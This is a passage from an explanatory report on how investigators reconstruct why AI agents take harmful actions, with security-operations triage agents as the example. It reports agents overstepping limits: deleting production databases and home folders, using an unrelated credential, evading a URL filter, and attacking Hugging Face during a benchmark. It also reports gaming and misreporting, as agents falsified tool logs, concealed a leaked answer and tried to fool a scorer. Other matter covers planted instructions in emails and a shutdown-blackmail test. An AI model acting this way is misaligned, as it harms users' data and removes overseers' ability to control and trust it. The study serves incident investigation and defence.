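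This gives a range of about 0.42 to 0.88. The formula is only approximate for 20 runs per group. Newcombe's method is better suited to small samples and gives about 0.35 to 0.81. By either method, the sentence made deletion much more likely. But the agent still deleted invoices in a quarter of the runs without it, so filtering out hidden instructions would not completely fix the problem.

The original deletion was a single run, and these rates can't show for certain what caused it, but they do limit how likely it is that the sentence was necessary. In 100 runs with the sentence, about 90 would end in deletion. At most 25 of those deletions would have happened without the sentence, so at least 65 of the 90 (72 percent) depended on it. Without the sentence, only 75 runs in 100 leave the invoices intact, so at most 75 of the 90 (83 percent) depended on it. The chance that the original deletion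 depended on the sentence is therefore about 72 to 83 percent, before allowing for the small samples.

A piece of evidence may have contributed to the deletion even if removing it changes nothing. Two emails might contain the same false claim, and removing only one would leave the other to mislead the agent, so the investigator would need to remove both. Removing text also shortens the input, so a useful control is to replace the suspicious sentence with a harmless one of similar length.

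The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. At 60 seconds per run, the average Google gives for its triage agent, the 40 runs above would take 40 minutes one after another. Reliably detecting a difference between 45 and 55 percent would take about 390 runs per group, or 13 hours in total. With 95 percent intervals, an investigator who tests 20 irrelevant pieces of evidence should expect about one to look important, so any positive result needs a second test on new runs.

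Tests need to be repeated because the agent's behavior varies between runs. In the example, the agent spares the invoices in one run out of ten even with the hidden sentence, so a single rerun in which it spares them would prove little. An engineer can usually reduce the randomness in a model's choice of words, but the tests then apply to a different configuration from the one in which the agent deleted the emails.

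A change of model version is a more serious problem. If the provider has retired the original model, reruns on its successor show how the new agent behaves. The investigator should first check how often the new agent makes the same mistake with all the evidence in place. If it never does, the reruns can't identify the cause.

It may also be impossible to restore some of the original state. The SOC may have no copy of the deleted emails, or a threat database may have added the attacker's address since the incident. The harness can replay saved tool results instead of querying live systems, but in a rerun the agent may run a search that the original agent never made, which would have no saved result.

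One way to limit this problem is to restart the agent partway through the run. Anthropic did this for its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) on Claude Mythos Preview. It took real transcripts of destructive actions by its coding agent, cut them off just before the action and had the model continue from there repeatedly. The model was generally less likely to take the destructive action if it reasoned in writing first. Restarting late takes less computation and needs less restored state, but it can test only the final decision. In the invoice case, it wouldn't show why the agent had broadened its search.

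### Changing a step in the reasoning

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, describes a version of the editing test for reasoning text. It rewrites one step to contradict the original, then has the agent generate the remaining steps and a new answer. The rewrite can flip the logic, reverse a fact, negate a premise or swap cause and effect. The score is:

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

Here a is the original answer, a* is the new one, and S is their similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1. This φ is unrelated to Shapley's. A φ near 0 means the contradiction barely changed the answer. The method counts a violation when the two answers are more similar than a set threshold and the rewrite was strong enough that it should have changed the answer.

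The experiment used an agent based on GPT-4o and a dataset of 500 questions. Khanzadeh flipped the logic of the first step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the answers were.

| Type of question | Mean φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the agent had to start from a premise denying that humans cause climate change, yet its final answer had a 0.97 similarity score with the original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is "reasoning theater" and that the answers come from what the model learned in training.

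The results don't establish this. Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed and corrected the contradiction in a later step. When it did, the later reasoning may well have produced the answer. The test would also record a violation for a person who was given a false premise about the climate and rejected it, even though their reasoning had worked as it should. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to block the correction as well, for instance by rewriting several steps. Khanzadeh leaves this to future work.

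Khanzadeh reports an overall violation rate of 76.7 percent over 30 reasoning traces, but the separate rates for general knowledge and science can't both come from those traces. A rounded rate of 92 percent requires at least 12 traces and one of 96 percent at least 23, for a total of at least 35. The paper doesn't explain how the 30 traces relate to the 500 questions. It also doesn't compare the results with unedited reruns, which would show how much the answers vary without any edits.

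The experiment tested answers to questions, not tool calls, so its rates don't apply to security agents. An investigator could still use the method by replacing "I have not checked the remaining messages" with "I have checked all 412 messages" and counting how often the agent goes on to delete the messages. If the rate stays the same, the log would show whether the agent ignored the sentence or checked the messages again.

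### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. Researchers can search these activations for information that the model's written text leaves out.

A probe is a simple detector for one concept that researchers choose in advance. To build one, they collect activations from contrasting texts, such as descriptions of an assistant writing code with and without a grader, and find the direction in which the two sets differ. Sparse autoencoders can pick up many concepts that nobody chose beforehand. They express each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large set learned without labels. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, so a name like "security bypass" is an interpretation.

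A feature may be active without influencing the agent's action. For example, a deception feature may be active because the model is reading about deception rather than planning it. To test for a causal effect, researchers use steering. They add the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and compare the model's behavior with and without the change. This is a counterfactual rerun that changes the model's internal state instead of its evidence.

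Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a method that needs no list of concepts in advance. Their Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, now or later:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The fraction measures how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. E averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts, which separates a general tendency to use a word from its use in one context. In the second line, W_U converts the result into a score for each word in the vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions.

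In one example relevant to a SOC, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its answer without explanation. While the model was processing those results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". An investigator who saw only the answer could not have told whether the model had recognised the attack or overlooked the text.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether such words correspond to causes. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in none of 180 runs, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words from the activations, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still declined in the other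 167 runs.

In another test, the researchers examined a model whose hidden aim they already knew, because other researchers had trained it to exploit biases in its grading system and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, and never appeared for a comparison model without that training.

In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers also warn that a well-practised behaviour may not pass through the part of the model that the lens reads. A blank result is therefore weak evidence that a model had no harmful plan.

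### Internal analyses of destructive actions

Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards apply these methods to actions like those in the invoice case, although mostly with coding agents. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied sessions in which an earlier version took hard-to-reverse actions without proper permission. For example, it deleted files without being asked to, or altered a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

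Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while "frustration", "paranoia" and "cautious" made them less common. Steering towards the calmer emotions also made the model reason less often before acting, which may explain the result. Anthropic then found the same pattern in unsteered transcripts. Positive emotions were stronger and caution was weaker just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions. Because the two tests agree, they are better evidence together than either would be alone.

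Another experiment shows how a feature's name can mislead. A user asked the agent to submit signed code, but the agent lacked the credentials and began searching another program's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening this feature reduced the search because the model tried ordinary methods instead, but strengthening it also reduced the search because the model refused to continue more often. An investigator who saw only that the feature was active could not have told whether it was increasing or reducing the agent's tendency to search.

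In a third case, a user had told the agent not to read certain database records, but one of its search queries was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when the agent wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the agent made it too broad by accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The agent then used the answer without disclosing it and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. A similar analysis could help show whether the broad search in the invoice case was a mistake or a choice, although the absence of a feature is weaker evidence than its presence.

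The later system cards mainly use another technique, in which a second model translates activations into sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes an agent that was not allowed direct internet access. In its reasoning, the agent described its next step as checking whether the network was reachable, but its command split a web address into pieces to get past a filter. The second model translated the agent's activations as describing a "trick to bypass URL filter". The command was already strong evidence, and an analyst could have found it in an ordinary log.

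Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that in some transcripts, the model took a consequential action the user had not requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. If this happened in a SOC, the log could show that no approval existed, but it might take a reading of the model's activations to distinguish a mistaken belief in approval from a deliberate violation. The two would call for different remedies. The system card gives no worked example or rate for this pattern. It also reports cases in which the model seemed to have chosen a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it.

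The translations can contain invented details, and Anthropic warns against treating them as reliable reports of a model's thoughts. For the June card, Anthropic's researchers checked translations about grading against separate probes. The probes were more active on the transcripts where the translations mentioned a grader. When the researchers then steered the model away from the idea of a grader, some habits in how it presented its work became less common. They also tried sparse autoencoders but couldn't measure the concept with them. For the September card, a Claude model searched the transcripts and grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

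These checks are useful, but Anthropic ran them on its own models, often on versions earlier than the released ones. The researchers also started mostly from transcripts that monitoring had flagged as worrying, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

### Who can run these tests

| Method | What the tester needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | A way to score altered alerts | The classifier's vendor, and customers if the product allows it |
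| Counterfactual reruns | Saved state, control of the harness and the same model version | A SOC that runs its own agent |
| Edited reasoning | The full reasoning text and a way to continue from an edited version | The model's developer, or anyone using an open-weight model |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and the Jacobian lens | The model's weights and activations | The model's developer, or anyone using an open-weight model |

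A SOC that uses a closed model through a vendor's product usually can't run any of the tests on reasoning or internal activity. It may also be unable to rerun the agent if the vendor controls the harness and updates the model without notice. A SOC with an open-weight model has more options, and Gurnee and colleagues point to public Jacobian lens results for such models on the website Neuronpedia. But few security teams have staff who can build a probe and test whether it works.

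A developer could still analyse a customer's incident later without having saved the activations, because running the same text through the same weights produces nearly the same activations again. The developer would need the exact text that the model received and wrote, including any hidden reasoning, and a copy of the model version that was in use. A SOC could therefore ask its vendor to keep both, and to analyse the model's internals or do a set of reruns after a serious incident.

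## Reconstructing what agents did after real incidents

After real incidents, investigators have mostly relied on surviving records, with little chance to rerun the agent or examine its internal activity. The best-documented cases come from outside SOCs. The deletions below happened in software development, and the largest case, the Hugging Face intrusion, began during an AI company's tests of its own models. In each case, it matters whether a claim comes from a system record, from the agent or from the people whose data or software was involved.

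### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Railway, which hosted the database, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

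According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files on Railway. It looked for an API token, a credential that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production data. Railway's API carried out the request without a confirmation step. Crane writes that the call took nine seconds, which Abdelwahab neither confirms nor disputes.

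Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains. He and Abdelwahab agree that it could also delete production volumes, but they disagree about why. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had access to the whole account because Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. But those limits apply to where a token works, and he mentions permissions for particular operations only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but one limited to the production project might not have.

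The two accounts also differ on the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane reports that his newest recoverable copy was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

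Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the customer's data. He said the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer. He doesn't say which copy Railway used or how long the recovery took. According to a reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway used a snapshot. The customer who started that thread had erased data with a command inside the database, described there as a very different situation. Whether deleted data can be recovered may therefore depend on which layer of the system deleted it.

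Press accounts of the incident conflict with these two sources and with each other. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane says the task was in staging. The agent did reach live infrastructure, but through a token that nobody had given it for the task. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* describes a series of commands, but Crane and Abdelwahab both print the same single request. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* puts the loss at an estimated three months of data. That matches the state of the restored database when Crane wrote his post, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the data was later recovered.

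### What the confession added

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. Its answer, which he calls a confession, begins with a rule against guessing, written in capital letters, and then lists what the agent had done wrong. The table compares this answer with the other two accounts.

| Fact | Agent's confession | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
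| The agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging | Yes | Only in quoting the agent | No |
| The agent didn't check the volume or read the documentation | Yes | Only in quoting the agent | No |
| A token made for domains could delete production data | No | Yes | Yes, it had account-wide access |
| The API deleted the volume immediately | No | Yes | Yes |
| The call took nine seconds | No | Yes | No |
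| State of the backups | No | Deleted with the volume | Appeared unavailable; off-site copies existed |

The confession added two claims. A complete log from Cursor could settle the first, about whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published one. The second, about staging, is harder to check because it concerns what led to the decision. It fits the known facts, since the task was in staging and the deleted volume was not, but the agent could have produced the same explanation just by reading the transcript and Crane's question.

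The confession may even overstate the agent's fault. Crane presents it as an admission that the agent violated every safety rule it had. But the rule the agent quotes about destructive actions covers "destructive/irreversible git commands", which are version control commands, and deleting a Railway volume isn't one. The agent reasons that deleting a volume is worse, so the rule must cover it too. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but whether the agent broke an explicit instruction is less clear than its apology suggests.

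The facts that determined the damage came from the infrastructure. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Both changes address weaknesses that the agent never mentioned in its confession. If PocketOS had relied on the agent's explanation alone, it might have concluded that it needed stricter instructions, and the token would still have been able to delete the database.

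The exact wording of the task and the agent's reasoning before the call have not been published, so it is still unknown why the agent chose deletion over a harmless way to fix the credential.

### 48,000 files and one deleted post

The evidence for a deletion in September 2026 is thinner, because it all comes from one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts that the developer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The last job involved replacing an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files there.

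The developer reported 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy and 48,218 to the live project. These figures add up, which shows only that the account is consistent. The Czech article *AI dostala přístup k počítači* (volny.centrum.cz) attributes the reported duration of 103 seconds to logs that the developer published. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is more cautious, saying in its headline that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files.

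The agent's own message was more useful here than in the PocketOS case. It told the developer, "stop and read this. I broke something." He could check this by opening a folder, so he didn't need to trust the agent's explanation to act on the warning. The supposed cause is also unusually easy to test. According to the Czech article, the agent had written a Python script that was meant to avoid symbolic links but didn't recognise junctions, a similar kind of pointer. Anyone with the script could run it on a harmless test folder and see whether it follows junctions. That test couldn't show whether the developer's description of his instructions was complete.

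The developer couldn't restore the files from the project's version history. Git, the version control system, still had an index that listed 7,221 file paths, but the agent had deleted the stored contents. The developer could use the list only to measure part of the loss.

A vendor with several reports can look for a pattern that one user can't see. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), this happened most often when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox. The model tried to redefine the setting that identifies the user's home folder to create a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. An explanation based on several cases is a better basis for a fix than one person's story, although this one is still the vendor's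 account of its own product.

### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in its internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

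The most detailed study of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with the research organisation Redwood Research. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR writes that OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, but that nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

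One of the investigators' two main sources was a copy of the storage area that the agents had used as a message board, with about 20 million files and folders. The agents had started their messages with the same two letters, which let the investigators pick out 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators examine the remaining entries, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

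The other source was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can show how agents attacked but not what share of agents attacked, because the search favoured those that did. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR's percentages therefore apply to agents that used the board, not to the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

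To check for missing transcripts, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The check works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, like a harness's log and an outside record. Many of the transcripts they had also contained gaps, partly because the agents' containers (the closed environments they ran in) had reset. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

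### Using agents to read agents

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the three investigators couldn't read them all. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the transcripts, divide the work among sub-agents and return extracts for people to inspect. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

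The investigators found serious errors in the analysis agents' work. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of the mistakes were in judgement. An agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

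GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed. A SOC that uses one model both to respond to alerts and to review the responses would have the same problem. Using a different model for the review would help, as would checking a random sample of runs by hand, including some that the reviewing model classified as harmless.

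### What the investigators concluded about motive

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program that would score their attempts worked. The agents' actions alone fit both explanations, because either goal would lead them to search the same datasets.

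The order of events supports METR's explanation well. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, which ExploitGym's developers estimate is true of 30 to 40 percent of its targets. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, so most of them had little use for an answer key. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Their messages and reasoning texts show them looking for a way past this check.

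The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. An investigator who knew only the real scoring rules would have struggled to understand the attack, because the agents' mistaken belief about those rules appears only in what they wrote.

METR gives no probability for its conclusion and is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones. The conclusion also describes the group as a whole, and individual agents had other reasons. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might supply the programs used in the test, and METR couldn't establish why some agents believed this. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help their peers. At least one refused and, in its reasoning, called another agent's activity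 malicious. A comment quotes this reasoning under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

The reasoning text may be better evidence here than usual. The agents made great efforts to falsify their recorded actions, but METR saw no interest in falsifying their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train models on that reasoning. The text is therefore less likely to be deliberately deceptive, although it could still leave out some causes of the agents' actions.

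A stronger test would be to rerun the incident, tell the agents the real scoring rules and see whether they still attack. METR couldn't do this with the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

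### Falsified and missing records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one case, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The mismatch made this test easy to spot, and the other examples METR found were also small and obvious. A hash chain would not have revealed any of them, because the entries were already false when the system wrote them.

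The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. More careful falsification would also have been harder to find. METR thinks large-scale falsification is unlikely because it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts too, but can't rule it out.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. The agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't make the copy until 20 July. METR found failed attempts to delete or edit messages and no successful ones, but it had no transcripts from those last days. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July while dealing with a previous security problem, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. The copy also leaves out files that some agents exchanged through outside services.

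METR also can't say whether the agents would have fooled the scorer or what they would have submitted, because the attack was cut short. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but doesn't know which.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could see and publish. It limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the credits, but acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A reader in the LessWrong thread called for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators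 have.

OpenAI's own report covers matters outside METR's remit. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI also claims in the report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident. METR thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions, but it didn't test the claim and hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

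## How security analysts use agents' explanations

Investigators can spend days on a serious incident, but an analyst closing a routine alert may have ten minutes and see only what the product displays. Few studies have observed how analysts use these displays. In the most detailed study, analysts copied most of an agent's text and evidence into their own reports but often changed the agent's conclusion or dropped the action it recommended.

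### What the display can answer

The display beside an agent's verdict may include a summary, a list of evidence, a diagram of the agent's steps, a confidence level and a history of its searches. Each part helps with only some of the five questions from the invoice case, which were what the agent did, on whose authority, on what evidence, why, and whether anyone can undo it:

| Part of the display | What it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
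|---|---|---|
| Summary | What the agent did | Whether the log agrees |
| Evidence list | What evidence the model had | Evidence the agent never looked for |
| Step diagram | What the agent did, and in what order | Which step changed the verdict |
| Confidence level | None of the five | How often verdicts at that level are right |
| Search history | Where the evidence came from | Whether the model received the full results |

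The step view in Microsoft's triage agent mainly shows what the agent did, and partly what evidence it had. The short explanation from Google's agent gives a reason, but only the agent's own account of it. A confidence level is useful only if the SOC has checked it against its own alerts, because a label that is right 99 percent of the time in the vendor's tests may be right much less often elsewhere.

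None of these parts shows who authorised an action or the deadline for undoing it. This matters little while an agent only reads logs, but the display for an agent that can delete email needs to include both.

### What analysts ask language models for

Analysts' questions are a good guide to what they want explained. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. GPT-4 worked as a chatbot, not an agent. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted to discuss. Three researchers sorted the queries by wording, subject and task.

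The largest group of queries, 31 percent according to Ndichu and colleagues, were about understanding, analysing or writing commands. An analyst might paste in an unfamiliar command from an alert and ask what it does. Another 22 percent were about writing or editing text. Of all interactions, 41 percent were one-off conversations. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves. They say products should show evidence rather than recommendations during investigations.

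The study's set-up may explain part of this pattern. GPT-4 couldn't look anything up, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, which limited its ability to judge alerts. The analysts were also volunteers, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries. The study didn't assess whether GPT-4's answers were correct, so it can't show whether the explanations led to better decisions.

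*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. SOC staff have traditionally worried about false alarms, but these interviewees worried more about missed attacks, which they expected to increase if colleagues relied too heavily on a model's answers.

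### An agent in a university SOC

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, tested an agent on live alerts. Two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC during a field study of about 14 months. They noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between systems and waiting for results, and little time on judgement. They therefore built an agent to collect the evidence and draft the report, and left the decision to the analyst.

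The agent starts from a ticket number. It checks the outside address in reputation services, which collect reports of malicious activity, and searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. It then identifies the machine's owner and writes a report with an assessment, a recommendation and supporting evidence. All its tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes time but can't delete or block anything. The interface displays every reasoning step, tool call and raw result, and keeps them after the run, so an analyst can find the search behind a particular claim.

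For the last four months, the researchers offered the agent to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. Most of the SOC's analysts were students. Six analysts used the agent on the study's 108 tickets, which date from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of the tickets. For each ticket, two researchers compared the agent's draft with the report the analyst filed. They coded 78 of the tickets independently and agreed on 2,322 of 2,340 coding decisions.

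The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text on 98 tickets, or 91 percent. They copied it essentially word for word on 35 and used part of it on 63. They agreed with its verdict on 67 percent of tickets and kept its recommendation on 69 percent. These rates depended heavily on the verdict in the draft:

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed the same verdict | Analyst kept the recommendation |
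|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 16 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| All | 108 | 72 (67%) | 74 (69%) |

The benign drafts recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to remove. Analysts kept the recommendation on 36 of the other 70 tickets (51 percent), which is a better estimate of how often they accepted the agent's advice to act. They deleted the proposed action from the remaining 34, although in two of those cases someone had already taken that action. Banstola and colleagues found no ticket where an analyst added an action the agent had not recommended.

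Analysts who deleted the recommendation usually kept most of the rest of the draft. The researchers scored how much of each draft's wording reached the final report, ignoring word order. The median was 94.2 percent when analysts removed the recommendation and 97.2 percent when they kept it. Low scores overstate reuse, because even a report written from scratch scores about 50 percent by mentioning the same addresses and machines.

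Analysts sent the agent a further message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. They asked it to explain its method or source on just one ticket. They may have asked so rarely partly because the interface already displayed the agent's steps. The researchers coded what analysts wrote and filed, so they couldn't tell how many of those steps the analysts read.

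### The 26 deleted doubts

On 26 tickets, the agent wrote in its draft that it was uncertain, and the analyst deleted this and closed the alert as benign. Fifteen of these alerts came from the same detection rule, which matches a type of web address used by Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel makes a service on an internal machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but students at this university also set them up for their own projects. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have learned it from any of its tools.

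Banstola and colleagues attribute the agent's uncertainty to this missing local knowledge rather than to poor reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that all 26 alerts were harmless. Nobody independently reinvestigated them, and an attacker's tunnel could look much like a student's. The analysts had also read the agent's draft before deciding, so their verdicts don't independently test its accuracy.

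The deletion also affects the audit trail, because the doubt remains only in the agent's log and someone who later reads only the ticket will find a confident verdict. It would be better to keep the doubt and add the analyst's reason for overriding it, for example: "The agent could not identify the tunnel's purpose. I closed the ticket as benign because student tunnels are common on this network." An investigator could then see that the analyst relied on what is common on the network and that nobody had confirmed who ran this tunnel.

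### Why analysts wanted screenshots

At first, the agent presented its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one repeated every query by hand. The researchers then changed the tool layer, the part of the software that carries out the agent's lookups, so that each lookup also opened the corresponding web page and saved a screenshot for the report.

The screenshots helped analysts verify the results the agent reported. If the agent writes that a reputation service flagged an address, the analyst can't tell from the sentence whether the service returned that result or the model invented it. The model could write only text, so it could not have produced the screenshot. Analysts also attached screenshots to their own reports already, and reviewers expected them.

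After the change, analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots on 95 of 105 tickets. Use of the agent also grew, from almost none of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9 percent in the last four. The median reuse score rose from 50.0 to 96.7 percent, but only three tickets came before the change, far too few for a reliable comparison.

Other changes may also have contributed. Analysts could write their own standing instructions for the agent, including how to lay out its reports. The median reuse score was 98.2 percent on the 55 tickets with an analyst's own instructions and 69.8 percent on the 38 with the original ones. A draft in an analyst's preferred layout is more similar to the report the analyst files. Analysts also chose whether to use the agent, so they could save it for tickets they expected it to handle well.

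Banstola and colleagues define verifiability as whether an analyst can confirm information without redoing the work. Information can be verifiable even when the agent's conclusion is wrong. In one ticket, the alert included a link to a web page about known malware, as background. The agent treated the malware as if it were on the university's machine and looked up its hash. A screenshot of that lookup would be genuine, and the file is malware, but nothing connected it to the machine. The analyst rejected the agent's verdict.

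The same problem could occur in the invoice case. A screenshot of the first 50 search results would show that the search had found phishing messages, but it would not include the 37 genuine invoices further down the list. The screenshots also come from the agent's own software, so they are not an outside record. They protect against text that the model invents, but not against a faulty tool or a search with the wrong dates.

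The agent did invent one detail in a draft, naming as suspicious a web address that was in neither the alert nor any tool result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but one discovered error can't show how often analysts would notice such errors. Measuring that would require a test with known mistakes in the drafts. The researchers also acknowledge that analysts used an unofficial tool at their own risk, which may have made them more careful than they would be with an approved product.

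### Trust and adoption
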